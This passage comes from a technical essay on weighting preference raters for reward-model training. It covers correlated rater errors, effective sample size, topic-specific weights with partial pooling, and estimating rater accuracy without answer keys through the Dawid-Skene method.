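| At random | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Because the comparison is hard | 1.02 | 0.66 |

If raters skip at random, one vote from the pair gives as much information as both would have. But if they are more likely to skip hard comparisons, one rater's skip suggests that the other may be guessing. Developers who know only that one rater answered and the other skipped can't tell whether to raise or lower the weight of the vote. They would need to measure how accurate each rater is when the other skips, using comparisons with known answers.

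When raters on a larger panel skip at random, the developer can use the model for the full panel and add up the probabilities of every combination of votes the missing raters might have cast. If two of five raters skip, there are four combinations to add for each possible answer. If skips depend on difficulty or on the other raters' responses, the model has to treat a skip as a third possible response. Five raters then have 243 possible response patterns instead of 32, and the developer has to estimate how each rater's skips relate to the others' votes.

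### What accuracies alone cannot determine

Suppose again that two raters each have accuracy 0.7, and let $b$ be the share of comparisons on which both are right. Both are then wrong on a share $b-0.4$, and when both answer, each vote should have weight $\tfrac12\log\frac{b}{b-0.4}$. This weight is 0.85 if $b$ is 0.49, 0.55 if $b$ is 0.60, and 0.42 if $b$ is 0.70, in which case the raters are copies. A rule that uses only the raters' accuracies gives the same weight in all three cases, so it can be exactly right for at most one value of $b$.

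An and Dasgupta (2026) prove in *When and How Often is Weighted Majority Vote Optimal Under Log Loss?* that any weighting strategy that depends only on accuracies, including a simple majority, is optimal under log loss only on a set of problems of measure zero. The diagonal of a square also has measure zero, so a point chosen at random in the square has no chance of landing exactly on it. Log loss is the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models.

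A rule can be close to optimal without being exactly optimal. For the two raters with $b$ at 0.60, log-odds weights raise the average log loss from 0.589 to 0.612 but don't change which labels are chosen. The theorem therefore gives little reason to avoid log-odds weights when choosing labels, but more reason to distrust the probabilities they produce.

Dependence can have a large effect on choices too. If three raters each have an accuracy of 0.7, their majority can be right anywhere from 55% of the time, if mistakes always come in pairs, to 100%, if no two raters are ever wrong together. Measuring the correlation between each pair of raters narrows this range but doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. Even if every pair has zero correlation, the majority can be right anywhere from 73% to 91% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with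 the general point that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies.

A developer who knows each rater's accuracy but not how their mistakes are related could choose the rule with the best worst-case result. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that, when there are two possible truths and two possible actions, this rule uses only the best source. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, log-odds weights are right 92.7% of the time if the raters are independent, but only 80% of the time under the least favourable dependence. Following one of the two best raters is right 90% of the time however the raters' mistakes are related.

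That is a good reason to be careful with a panel whose best rater is already very accurate. For a panel of similar raters, the same advice would mean paying for five labels and using one. Having the whole panel judge some comparisons with known answers would show how often its members are wrong together, and could rule out the worst cases.

### Can a large enough group overcome shared mistakes?

For a group of $n$ raters, let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of a vote, counting 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\kappa$ be the average covariance between the votes of two different raters. The share of correct votes then has a variance of

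$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\kappa.$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term but not necessarily $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ also shrinks towards zero as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near the raters' average accuracy, and the majority is almost certain to be right as long as that average stays clearly above one half. Pivato (2017) proves this in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* for a wide class of voting rules, including rules for more than two options. Krishna Ladha proved a similar result for two options in 1992.

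Suppose a developer hires raters from many small teams, and the three members of each team always agree. Each rater shares mistakes with only two others, so $\kappa$ approaches zero as more teams join. A group of 300 raters is as accurate as 100 independent ones. If everyone instead follows one leader, $\kappa$ stays the same as the group grows. If raters are 70% accurate and follow the leader half the time, a majority vote of five is right 75% of the time. In a very large group, that falls to 70%, because most raters are wrong whenever the leader is.

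A large group can still find the correct answer when the covariance doesn't vanish, as long as the correlation is below a limit that Karge derives from an existing jury theorem. For raters of accuracy 0.7 choosing between two responses, the limit is about 0.08, which corresponds to following the leader 29% of the time. If raters follow the leader less often than that, most of them vote correctly even when the leader is wrong.

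Pivato also describes a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. If all voters base their opinions on the same few sources, even a very large group can be no more reliable than those sources. This applies directly to preference labels because everyone who rates a comparison reads the same two responses. If one response contains a false claim that sounds right and nobody looks it up, the hundredth rater is as likely to believe it as the first. Giving a few raters the time and reference material to check the claim would improve the label more than adding another hundred raters who only read the responses.

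## How correlated are real raters, and how much does reweighting recover?

In one experiment, nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that their votes were worth about two independent votes, and common reweighting methods recovered little of the loss. Other researchers have improved accuracy by several points by modelling how AI judges depend on each other. We know much less about people who label preferences, although some indirect evidence suggests they share mistakes too.

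### Kish's formula

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would carry about as much information as a correlated panel. For $n$ raters whose errors have a mean correlation of $r$, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If the raters are equally accurate, the share of correct votes varies as much from one comparison to the next as it would among $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent raters. For example, the earlier group of five raters who follow the same leader half the time has a correlation of 0.25, so its effective number is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 2.5. That fits the 75% accuracy of its majority vote, which is between the accuracy of one rater and that of three independent raters.

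The formula is a poorer guide to accuracy in large panels. As more raters follow this leader, the effective number of raters rises towards 1/0.25, or 4, even though the majority ends up no more accurate than one rater.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer. A fourth test used 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a preference benchmark with fixed correct answers.

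On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli simulated how independent judges would vote, using each judge's error rates, estimated separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, against 72% for the real majority. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. The true share could be larger, because an item can be hard for models even when people agree on it.

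A disputed answer key can also make judges look correlated. Suppose nine judges choose between two answers, each is independently right 90% of the time, and the key is wrong on 10% of items. Scored against that key, each judge appears 82% accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39 because most of them seem to fail together whenever the key is wrong. This probably explains part of Kohli's result, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But it can't easily explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench.

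The table gives each rule's accuracy in percent. Dawid-Skene estimates every judge's error rates from the votes alone, while the next two rules use the correct answers to set their weights.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
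| Weights based on correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Kohli concludes that established methods close at most 11% of the gap, even with the correct answers. But the 11% comes from running Dawid-Skene on AlphaNLI without those answers. Accuracy weights, which did use them, added at most 0.2 percentage points. They could add little more because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. When weights are proportional to accuracies this similar, any five judges outvote any four in a choice between two options, as in the earlier panels of similar raters. The failure of these weights is therefore weak evidence about correlation.

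Weights based on correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli leaves these weights out of the 11% figure because they were unstable.

Following the best single judge closed more of the gap: 46% on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. This is also a weighted vote, with all the weight on one judge, so Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation seems too strong to me. A developer would need known answers to find the best judge. Kohli's figures are also slightly inflated, because Kohli used the same items to pick that judge and to measure its accuracy.

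### What the human figures leave out

Kohli also reports an effective number for people of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for models. Kohli calculated these numbers by drawing ten labels for each item from that item's pool of 100 and treating the draws as ten interchangeable raters, rather than following individual people from item to item.

This procedure removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, so the simulated raters are correlated only because some items divide people more than others. Suppose 95% of people choose the majority answer on half the items, and 60% do on the other half. Ten simulated raters would then have a correlation of 0.18 and an effective number of 3.9.

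Because the answer key is the human majority's answer, mistakes that most people make also count as correct. If 80 people out of 100 misread a sentence, the other 20 are marked wrong. This gives people an advantage over the models, which Kohli scores against the same key.

Real annotators aren't interchangeable either. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares four people on a similar task and reports that one chose "neutral" most often, while another chose "contradiction" most often. A developer therefore can't use Kohli's human figures to determine how correlated a team of paid preference raters would be, especially if they all trained on the same guidelines.

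### Why other researchers gained more

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their dependence models on six AI judges and three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. They fitted the models to the judges' votes without using the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
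|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80 | 69 | 60 |
| Weights that assume independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Weights corrected for dependence | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Corrected weights and patterns of agreement | 90 | 79 | 68 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from better weights. The last row adds information from how agreement between judges changes with the correct answer, for example if two judges agree more often on toxic comments than on harmless ones. The earlier derivation showed that agreement between pairs of judges can't provide this information in a preference comparison with randomly ordered responses, so only the gain from better weights could carry over.

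*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used panels of 11 to 20 smaller models as judges on 12 datasets. Its method separates the judges' scores into a part that reflects quality and parts that reflect other shared influences, such as a preference for long responses. One version beat a simple majority vote on all six classification and preference datasets, and on a dataset of summaries it raised the result from 60% to 81%. But averaging the judges' scores instead of counting their votes gave 68% on that dataset, so some of the increase came from using graded scores.

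Another version of CARE did worse than a simple majority on three of the six datasets. By default, it assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If a panel agreed more about length than about quality, the method could end up measuring length instead.

These gains are compatible with Kohli's measurements because a low effective number doesn't limit how much accuracy better weights can recover. The earlier panel had three copies with accuracy 0.7 and one independent rater with accuracy 0.8. Three of its six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.6. Correct weights still raise the panel's accuracy from 70% to 80%. If four equally accurate raters had a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the effective number would also be 1.6, but unequal weights would not improve accuracy.

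Kohli's panel was closer to this even pattern, since removing any one judge changed the effective number by at most 0.13. Kohli didn't test either of the two dependence models but predicts that methods like CARE would face the same limit. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't compare their results with the best single judge, which was often the strongest option in Kohli's experiment. Testing all these methods on the same votes would separate the effect of the method from that of the panel.

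A few human labels can also help if the judges differ enough from each other. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) describes simulations of a method that uses 100 or 400 human labels to correct for a bias shared by 20 AI judges. The bias increased the error only when the judges were nearly identical and their scores also aligned poorly with human preferences. Judges whose preferences were the exact opposite of people's were still useful, because the human labels showed that their scores had to be reversed.

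When every judge has the same bias, collecting new evidence may help more than reweighting the judges. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a shared background note that was sometimes false. One note misdated the publication of *The Hobbit* by a day, which led two judges to support the wrong label. The JABER system estimated that this label was 76% likely to be correct, but it also flagged a possible shared bias and requested a check from a model that had not seen the note. That check restored the correct label. Across 40 claims, JABER made no errors and a version that assumed independence made one, a difference too small to prove much.

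### Evidence from people

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) say in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the correlation among RLHF raters "has not been directly measured". They suggest that raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may err together. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth only 48 independent raters.

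Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish correlation from a bias that shifts the average. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response. The overall share of labels favoring that response rises by three points whether or not the raters are correlated, and hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. The size of any such effect among real preference raters is unknown.

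*Play Favorites* (2025) offers a rough estimate of the correlation between raters who share guidelines and training. Three people from an in-house team scored each AI response on several qualities. The team averaged 91% accuracy on a sample that more experienced annotators had labelled. At that accuracy, three independent raters would all agree about 75% of the time, but the team's three raters all agreed 81% of the time. If there were only two possible scores, that would imply a correlation of about 0.23 and an effective number of 2.1 raters out of three. Accuracy differed between qualities, which may explain some of the extra agreement. However, the experienced annotators had trained on the same guidelines, so their labels could repeat the team's mistakes and hide some shared error.

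Agreement between raters can't replace this kind of estimate, because Kish's formula needs the correlation between their errors. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.24 between single raters' preference ratings of text, and 0.31 for audio. It would be a mistake to put 0.24 into the formula, which would give nine raters an effective number of 3.1.

Disagreement between groups is equally hard to interpret. Jha looked at 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. The members of each group might share a bias, but four independent raters, each with an accuracy of about 0.82, would produce nearly the same rate.

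The evidence is clearer that people are too lenient when they check AI-written summaries. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined datasets in which a summary should count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. They selected summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five AI judges had all flagged the same problem, or had at least each found some unsupported sentence. A human reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged and confirmed 61 as errors. This is not an overall error rate, because the summaries were selected for likely errors. The datasets also have only one combined human label per summary, so they can't be used to measure how often two people miss the same error.

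Other biases push human labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. If those raters' inconsistency were just random noise, it would probably cancel out more often. Zhao and colleagues linked a shared influence to response length, but they studied AI judges, so their result doesn't measure how strongly human raters favour long responses.

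Modelling correlation can also improve labels from people. In *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) compare their correlation model with established methods and report that it had the highest average accuracy across 17 real crowdsourcing datasets. A developer can't infer from an average over many tasks how much the model would improve preference labels.

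People and models seem to make different mistakes on at least one task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares human and AI judgments of whether images are synthetic. Across 999 images, correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between AI models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. Two models correlated at 0.75 would have an effective number of 1.1, while a model and a human judgment correlated at 0.30 would have one of 1.5.

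That advantage shrinks if people rely on AI for their answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. If five preference raters copied the same assistant half the time, and it was as accurate as they were, their effective number would again be 2.5, as it was when raters copied the leader in the first example. NVIDIA's rule against raters using AI models therefore helps keep their errors independent.

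## Should a rater's weight depend on the topic?

A rater's weight should depend on the topic if the rater's accuracy does. The classical rule still holds within each topic, with the rater's accuracy on that topic in place of their overall accuracy. But the developer then has to estimate many more accuracies from the same number of labels, and topic weights based on only a few labels can be worse than weighting all raters equally.

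### The same rule within each topic

Suppose the developer knows the topic $t$ of each comparison, rater $i$ is right with probability $p_{it}$ on every comparison in that topic, and raters err independently within a topic. Then the earlier derivation of the log-odds weights applies to each topic separately, with $p_{it}$ in place of $p_i$.

Take three raters who judge equal numbers of medicine and code comparisons:

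| | Accuracy on medicine | Accuracy on code | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Rater 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The overall accuracies give weights of 1.10, 1.10 and 0.41. No rater outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority and is right 79% of the time. With topic weights, the raters get 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 on medicine, so rater 1 decides alone. Rater 2 decides alone on code, and overall accuracy rises to 90%.

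The two rules differ only when the specialist disagrees with both other raters. The specialist is right and the other two are wrong on 14.4% of comparisons, and the reverse is true on 3.6%. If rater 1 chooses A on a medical question and the others choose B, the overall weights give B a 0.60 probability of being better, but A is better with probability 0.80.

No other fixed weights would do better than 79% on this panel, since following rater 1 or rater 2 on every topic gives 75%. The developer might not notice the loss, because 79% is also the accuracy to expect from three independent raters whose accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60 are the same on every topic.

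Some recent methods make this mistake by design. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) averages each expert's accuracy over all contexts before discussing log-odds weights. Huang and colleagues' preference-training method gives each annotator a single reliability score. Both methods would treat raters 1 and 2 as interchangeable.

### When topics change who is best

A change of topic doesn't always require new weights. If the change multiplies every rater's log-odds of being correct by the same factor, as difficulty does in the GLAD model, the same relative weights remain best. When raters specialize, the relative weights need to change with the topic, because the best rater on one topic can be among the worst on another.

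*Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which all workers are better than chance on one type of task and worse than chance, by the same margin, on the other. If the two types are equally common, a vote with any fixed weights is right only half the time, however many workers vote. With separate weights for each type, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of workers.

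When everyone beats chance on every topic, a large enough panel will also be right with fixed weights, but it needs more people than it would with topic weights. With three medicine specialists and three code specialists of the kind above, a simple majority is right 91% of the time, compared with 97% for topic weights. The gap grows with the number of topics. *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (2020) analyses workers who each have one specialty and are less accurate elsewhere. If there are ten equally common specialties and workers can only guess outside their own, the standard bound on the error rate that the paper uses implies that a simple majority needs ten times as many labels as the best weights for the same guarantee.

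If nobody recorded the topics, a method from Mandal and colleagues can sometimes recover them from the votes. It measures how closely the workers' votes on each pair of tasks match, then separates tasks on which the whole group is strong from those on which it is weak. In their experiments, grouping tasks this way before estimating labels helped on most datasets. But the method couldn't separate medicine from code in the example, because the panel as a whole is equally strong on both. Developers can usually identify the topic more easily by reading the prompt.

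### Too few labels per topic

According to *ResponseRank*, 227 people labelled MultiPref. With four labels on each comparison, they gave an average of 184 labels each, or about 18 per topic if the developer distinguishes ten topics. Even if every comparison had a known answer, the estimated accuracy of a rater whose true accuracy is 0.75 would have a standard error of 3 percentage points overall and 10 on each topic.

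Partial pooling reduces this noise by pulling a rater's accuracy on each topic towards that rater's overall accuracy. Suppose rater $i$ gets $c_{it}$ of $m_{it}$ test comparisons right on topic $t$ and has an overall accuracy of $\bar p_i$. A simple pooled estimate is

$$\hat p_{it} = \frac{c_{it} + k\,\bar p_i}{m_{it}+k}.$$

The rater's overall accuracy counts as much as $k$ test comparisons on the topic. The estimate stays near the overall accuracy when the rater has few results on the topic, and approaches the rater's score on the topic as results accumulate.

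For example, suppose three raters each have an accuracy of 0.75 on every topic. The developer knows their overall accuracy but tests each on only five medical comparisons. By luck, they get five, four and three right. The table uses $k = 20$ for the pooled estimates.

| Medical tests right | Unpooled accuracy | Unpooled weight | Pooled accuracy | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.80 | 1.39 |
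| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

With the unpooled weights, the rater with the perfect score decides every medical comparison, and accuracy is 75%. The pooled weights amount to a simple majority vote, which is right 84% of the time. The gap is similar when averaged over all possible test results, with accuracy of 76% for unpooled weights and 84% for pooled weights.

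Pooling need not hide real specialists. If rater 1 in the medicine-and-code panel gets nine of ten medical tests right and the others get six each, the pooled accuracies with the same $k$ are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Rater 1's weight is then 1.39, which exceeds the other two combined (1.25), so the specialist can already outvote them both.

The right $k$ depends on how much raters' accuracies really vary between topics. For an overall accuracy of 0.75, a $k$ of 20 suits topic accuracies that typically differ from it by about 9 percentage points. A developer can estimate this variation by pooling data from all raters. Han and colleagues similarly learn a shared distribution of accuracy across raters, and the same approach would work across topics.

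### Setting weights with a short test

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes testing people on each issue before they vote on it. Participants write multiple-choice questions, review each other's questions and then answer some they haven't seen. One version turns the test score $s$, between 0 and 1, into the weight

$$\log\frac{s+\varepsilon}{1-s+\varepsilon}.$$

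The small $\varepsilon$ keeps a perfect score from producing an infinite weight. But Manfredi's calculations use ten questions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, which leaves the weights very sensitive to luck. A perfect score gives a weight of 4.62, and one mistake cuts that to 1.81 if each question has four options. One person with a perfect score therefore outvotes two people who each made one mistake. A person who knows 90% of the answers gets a perfect score about a third of the time. With partial pooling as above, ten right answers would give a weight of 1.61 and nine would give 1.39.

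Developers would also need to change the scoring rule before using it for comparisons between two responses. The rule subtracts points for wrong answers so that guessing scores zero on average. With two options, someone who gets seven of ten right scores 0.4, which gives them a negative weight even though they do better than chance. The formula should use the share of correct answers instead.

Manfredi proves that giving more weight to more accurate raters increases the correct side's average lead, compared with equal weights of the same average size. This doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote, because unequal weights also make the lead more variable. For raters with accuracies of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.73, giving all the weight to the best one increases the average lead but lowers the vote's accuracy from 83% to 75%. Manfredi's calculations for 501 hypothetical voters do show gains in accuracy,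 mostly where voters are barely better than chance on average and differ widely in accuracy.

### Skipping as a form of weighting

If raters skip topics they don't know, one weight per rater can be enough. Suppose raters 1 and 2 answer only in their specialties, while rater 3 answers everything. Each specialist's accuracy on answered comparisons is now 0.9, so a fixed weight of 2.20 lets the specialist outvote rater 3 whenever they disagree, and accuracy is 90%. A simple majority would be right only 75% of the time, because a coin toss would settle every disagreement.

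However, the developer learns nothing about how accurate the specialists are on the topics they skip. Partial pooling makes this worse because it assigns a rater with no answers on a topic their overall accuracy, which is measured only on topics they chose to answer. Rater 1's estimated accuracy on code would be 0.9, when their true accuracy is 0.6. If the developer then removed the skip button, accuracy would fall back to 79%. When the two specialists agreed, the weights would imply odds of 81 to 1 that they were right, but the true odds would be 13.5 to 1. Testing raters on some of the comparisons they skip would prevent this.

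Lawyers seem to skip partly by topic. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal work and let them skip tasks outside their expertise. The average skip rate was about 13% on transactional tasks, such as summarizing a credit agreement, and 5% on litigation tasks. More of the lawyers practised litigation than transactional law, which fits this pattern. The lawyers who compared pairs of responses chose the one intended to be better 66.5% of the time on transactional tasks and 67.3% on litigation tasks.

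These figures may be nearly equal because lawyers skipped the tasks they would have got wrong, or because accuracy hardly differs between the two areas. Even if the lawyers had guessed on every transactional task they skipped, their accuracy would have fallen only to about 64%. A better test would compare litigators and transactional lawyers on the same tasks.

### Are experts more accurate?

Raters with more expertise give different labels. MultiPref's experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha found that even when the experts were unanimous and the other raters were too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties. MultiPref has no answer key, so this doesn't show that the experts were right. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which is a reason to doubt that a relevant degree makes someone 90% accurate on preference comparisons.

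Scoring raters against an AI judge would probably favour the crowd workers. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who estimated raters' accuracy on each topic this way could give experts too little weight.

Expertise may also help less on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts classified texts from published studies and agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If the experts were equally accurate and erred independently, their accuracies would be about 96% and 72%, and their log-odds weights 3.3 and 1.0. Crowd workers agreed less than experts on the first kind of text, but their agreement did not fall in the same way on the second. One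 weight per topic would not account for this difference between the two kinds of text.

In the legal study, the lawyers' measured accuracy depends on how the better response is defined. Yang and colleagues defined it as the one an AI model wrote when told to produce higher-quality work. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience chose it 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years chose it only 56% of the time. Log-odds weights would therefore give the less experienced lawyers more than four times as much influence. However, the intended better response was almost always longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker response to be the longer one, the share choosing the intended better response fell from 70% to 44%. The most senior lawyers may be worse judges of these tasks, or they may be less impressed by length.

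### Sending comparisons to suitable raters

If a specialist would decide the result anyway, the developer can save money by asking only that specialist. In the medicine-and-code example, sending each comparison to the specialist in its topic gives the same 90% accuracy with one label instead of three.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task. When the most expert teacher judged each comparison, a simulated walker earned an average reward of 890, against 259 with randomly chosen teachers. This shows how much choosing teachers by expertise could help, but the algorithm was given each teacher's exact expertise. No teacher was reliable on comparisons that spanned two areas, and a prompt asking for code to analyse a clinical trial could raise the same difficulty.

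*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) jointly selects each comparison and the rater who labels it. In its model, each rater has a reliability $\beta$ for each topic and chooses the response with the higher reward with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. The log-odds weight is then $\beta\Delta$, so on any one comparison the best weights are proportional to the raters' reliabilities on the comparison's topic.

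However, the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative for training a reward model. In this model, one label gives $\beta^2\sigma(\beta\Delta)[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)]$ of information about the reward difference. If $\Delta$ is 1, this is 0.20 for a $\beta$ of 1, 0.42 for a $\beta$ of 2 and 0.28 for a $\beta$ of 4. A rater who almost never errs shows which response is better but reveals little about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues therefore choose comparisons and raters for what they add to the reward estimate. Their main theory assumes that the developer knows every $\beta$, though they also estimate these values from past preference data.

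Experts also cost more. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes each teacher's fee in the decision, so its algorithm can choose a cheap, less reliable teacher or ask nobody. In the legal study, Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at 1,000 dollars an hour and that of lawyers from a data company at 125 dollars. The median comparison took just under two minutes, which works out to about 32 dollars for a large-firm lawyer and 4 dollars for a data-company lawyer. A developer could therefore buy eight judgments from the cheaper group for the price of one from a large firm. If those eight lawyers each had an accuracy of 0.67 and erred independently, their majority would be right 83% of the time. The large-firm lawyer would have to be at least that accurate to be worth the fee, though a lower accuracy would be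 enough if the eight shared a mistake such as favouring the longer response.

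## Can the weights be learned without knowing the right answers?

The weights can often be learned without knowing the right answers. If raters err independently and most of them do better than chance, their pattern of agreement shows how accurate each one is. The Dawid-Skene model, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates the raters' accuracies and the correct answers together from the votes alone. But its accuracy estimates are highest for raters who always agree with each other, even if they agree because they copy each other.

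### Guess, score, update, repeat

Li and Yu set out the general model, in which each rater has a separate set of error rates for each correct answer. A single accuracy per rater is enough when a developer assigns responses to positions A and B at random and raters ignore position. Han and colleagues also recommend using a single accuracy when the categories have no natural order, as when people choose between two brands.

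Suppose five raters judge ten comparisons:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A |
| Rater 2 | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A |
| Rater 3 | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Rater 4 | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Rater 5 | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | B |

The algorithm first guesses the answers by majority vote. The vote is 4 to 1 on each of the first nine comparisons, and B wins comparison 10 by 3 to 2. The algorithm then scores each rater against these guesses. Raters 1 and 2 each match nine of the ten, which gives them a log-odds weight of 2.20, and the others each match seven, which gives them 0.85.

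With these weights, A wins comparison 10 by 4.39 to 2.54, which gives A a probability of 0.86. The other nine answers stay the same, each with a probability above 0.99. The algorithm then rescores the raters, counting comparison 10 as 0.86 of a correct answer for raters 1 and 2 and as 0.14 for the other three. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | Accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | Accuracy of raters 3, 4 and 5 | Probability of A on comparison 10 |
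|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.999 |
| Final | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Raters 3, 4 and 5 lose their majority because they seldom agree on other comparisons. Any two of them agree on only four comparisons out of ten, fewer than the five expected if they chose at random.

No round lowers the probability of the recorded votes under the model, but the process can still settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Li and Yu found that the process comes close to the best possible rule when most raters are better than chance.

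### Why agreement reveals accuracy

If raters $i$ and $k$ err independently, they agree with probability $a_{ik} = p_ip_k + (1-p_i)(1-p_k)$. Rearranging gives

$$2a_{ik}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_k-1).$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and solving them for the first rater gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64, so $2p_1-1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three accuracies are therefore either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

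Both solutions predict exactly the same votes, because reversing every correct answer turns one into the other. More data therefore can't show which is right. The developer has to assume that most raters beat chance, and starting from a majority vote builds in that assumption. Han and colleagues use a stricter version, which rules out any rater who does worse than random guessing.

The assumption can fail on part of a dataset. If raters are right only 40% of the time on some topic, and a developer fits the model to that topic separately, the model will estimate their accuracy at 60% and reverse the labels.

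The method needs at least three raters who judge overlapping sets of comparisons, because two raters provide only one equation for two unknowns. Agreement can't be measured when only one person judges each comparison, as in PRISM.

### Ten right out of ten

In the example, raters 1 and 2 end with an accuracy of 1, and so an infinite weight, from ten comparisons. Any rater who gets ten out of ten test questions right also gets an infinite weight. A standard remedy is to add one imagined success and one imagined failure to each rater's record. The weight for a perfect score is then $\log(11/1)$, or 2.40, and for nine out of ten it is $\log(10/2)$, or 1.61. With this change, the algorithm still chooses A on comparison 10, but with a probability of 0.97.

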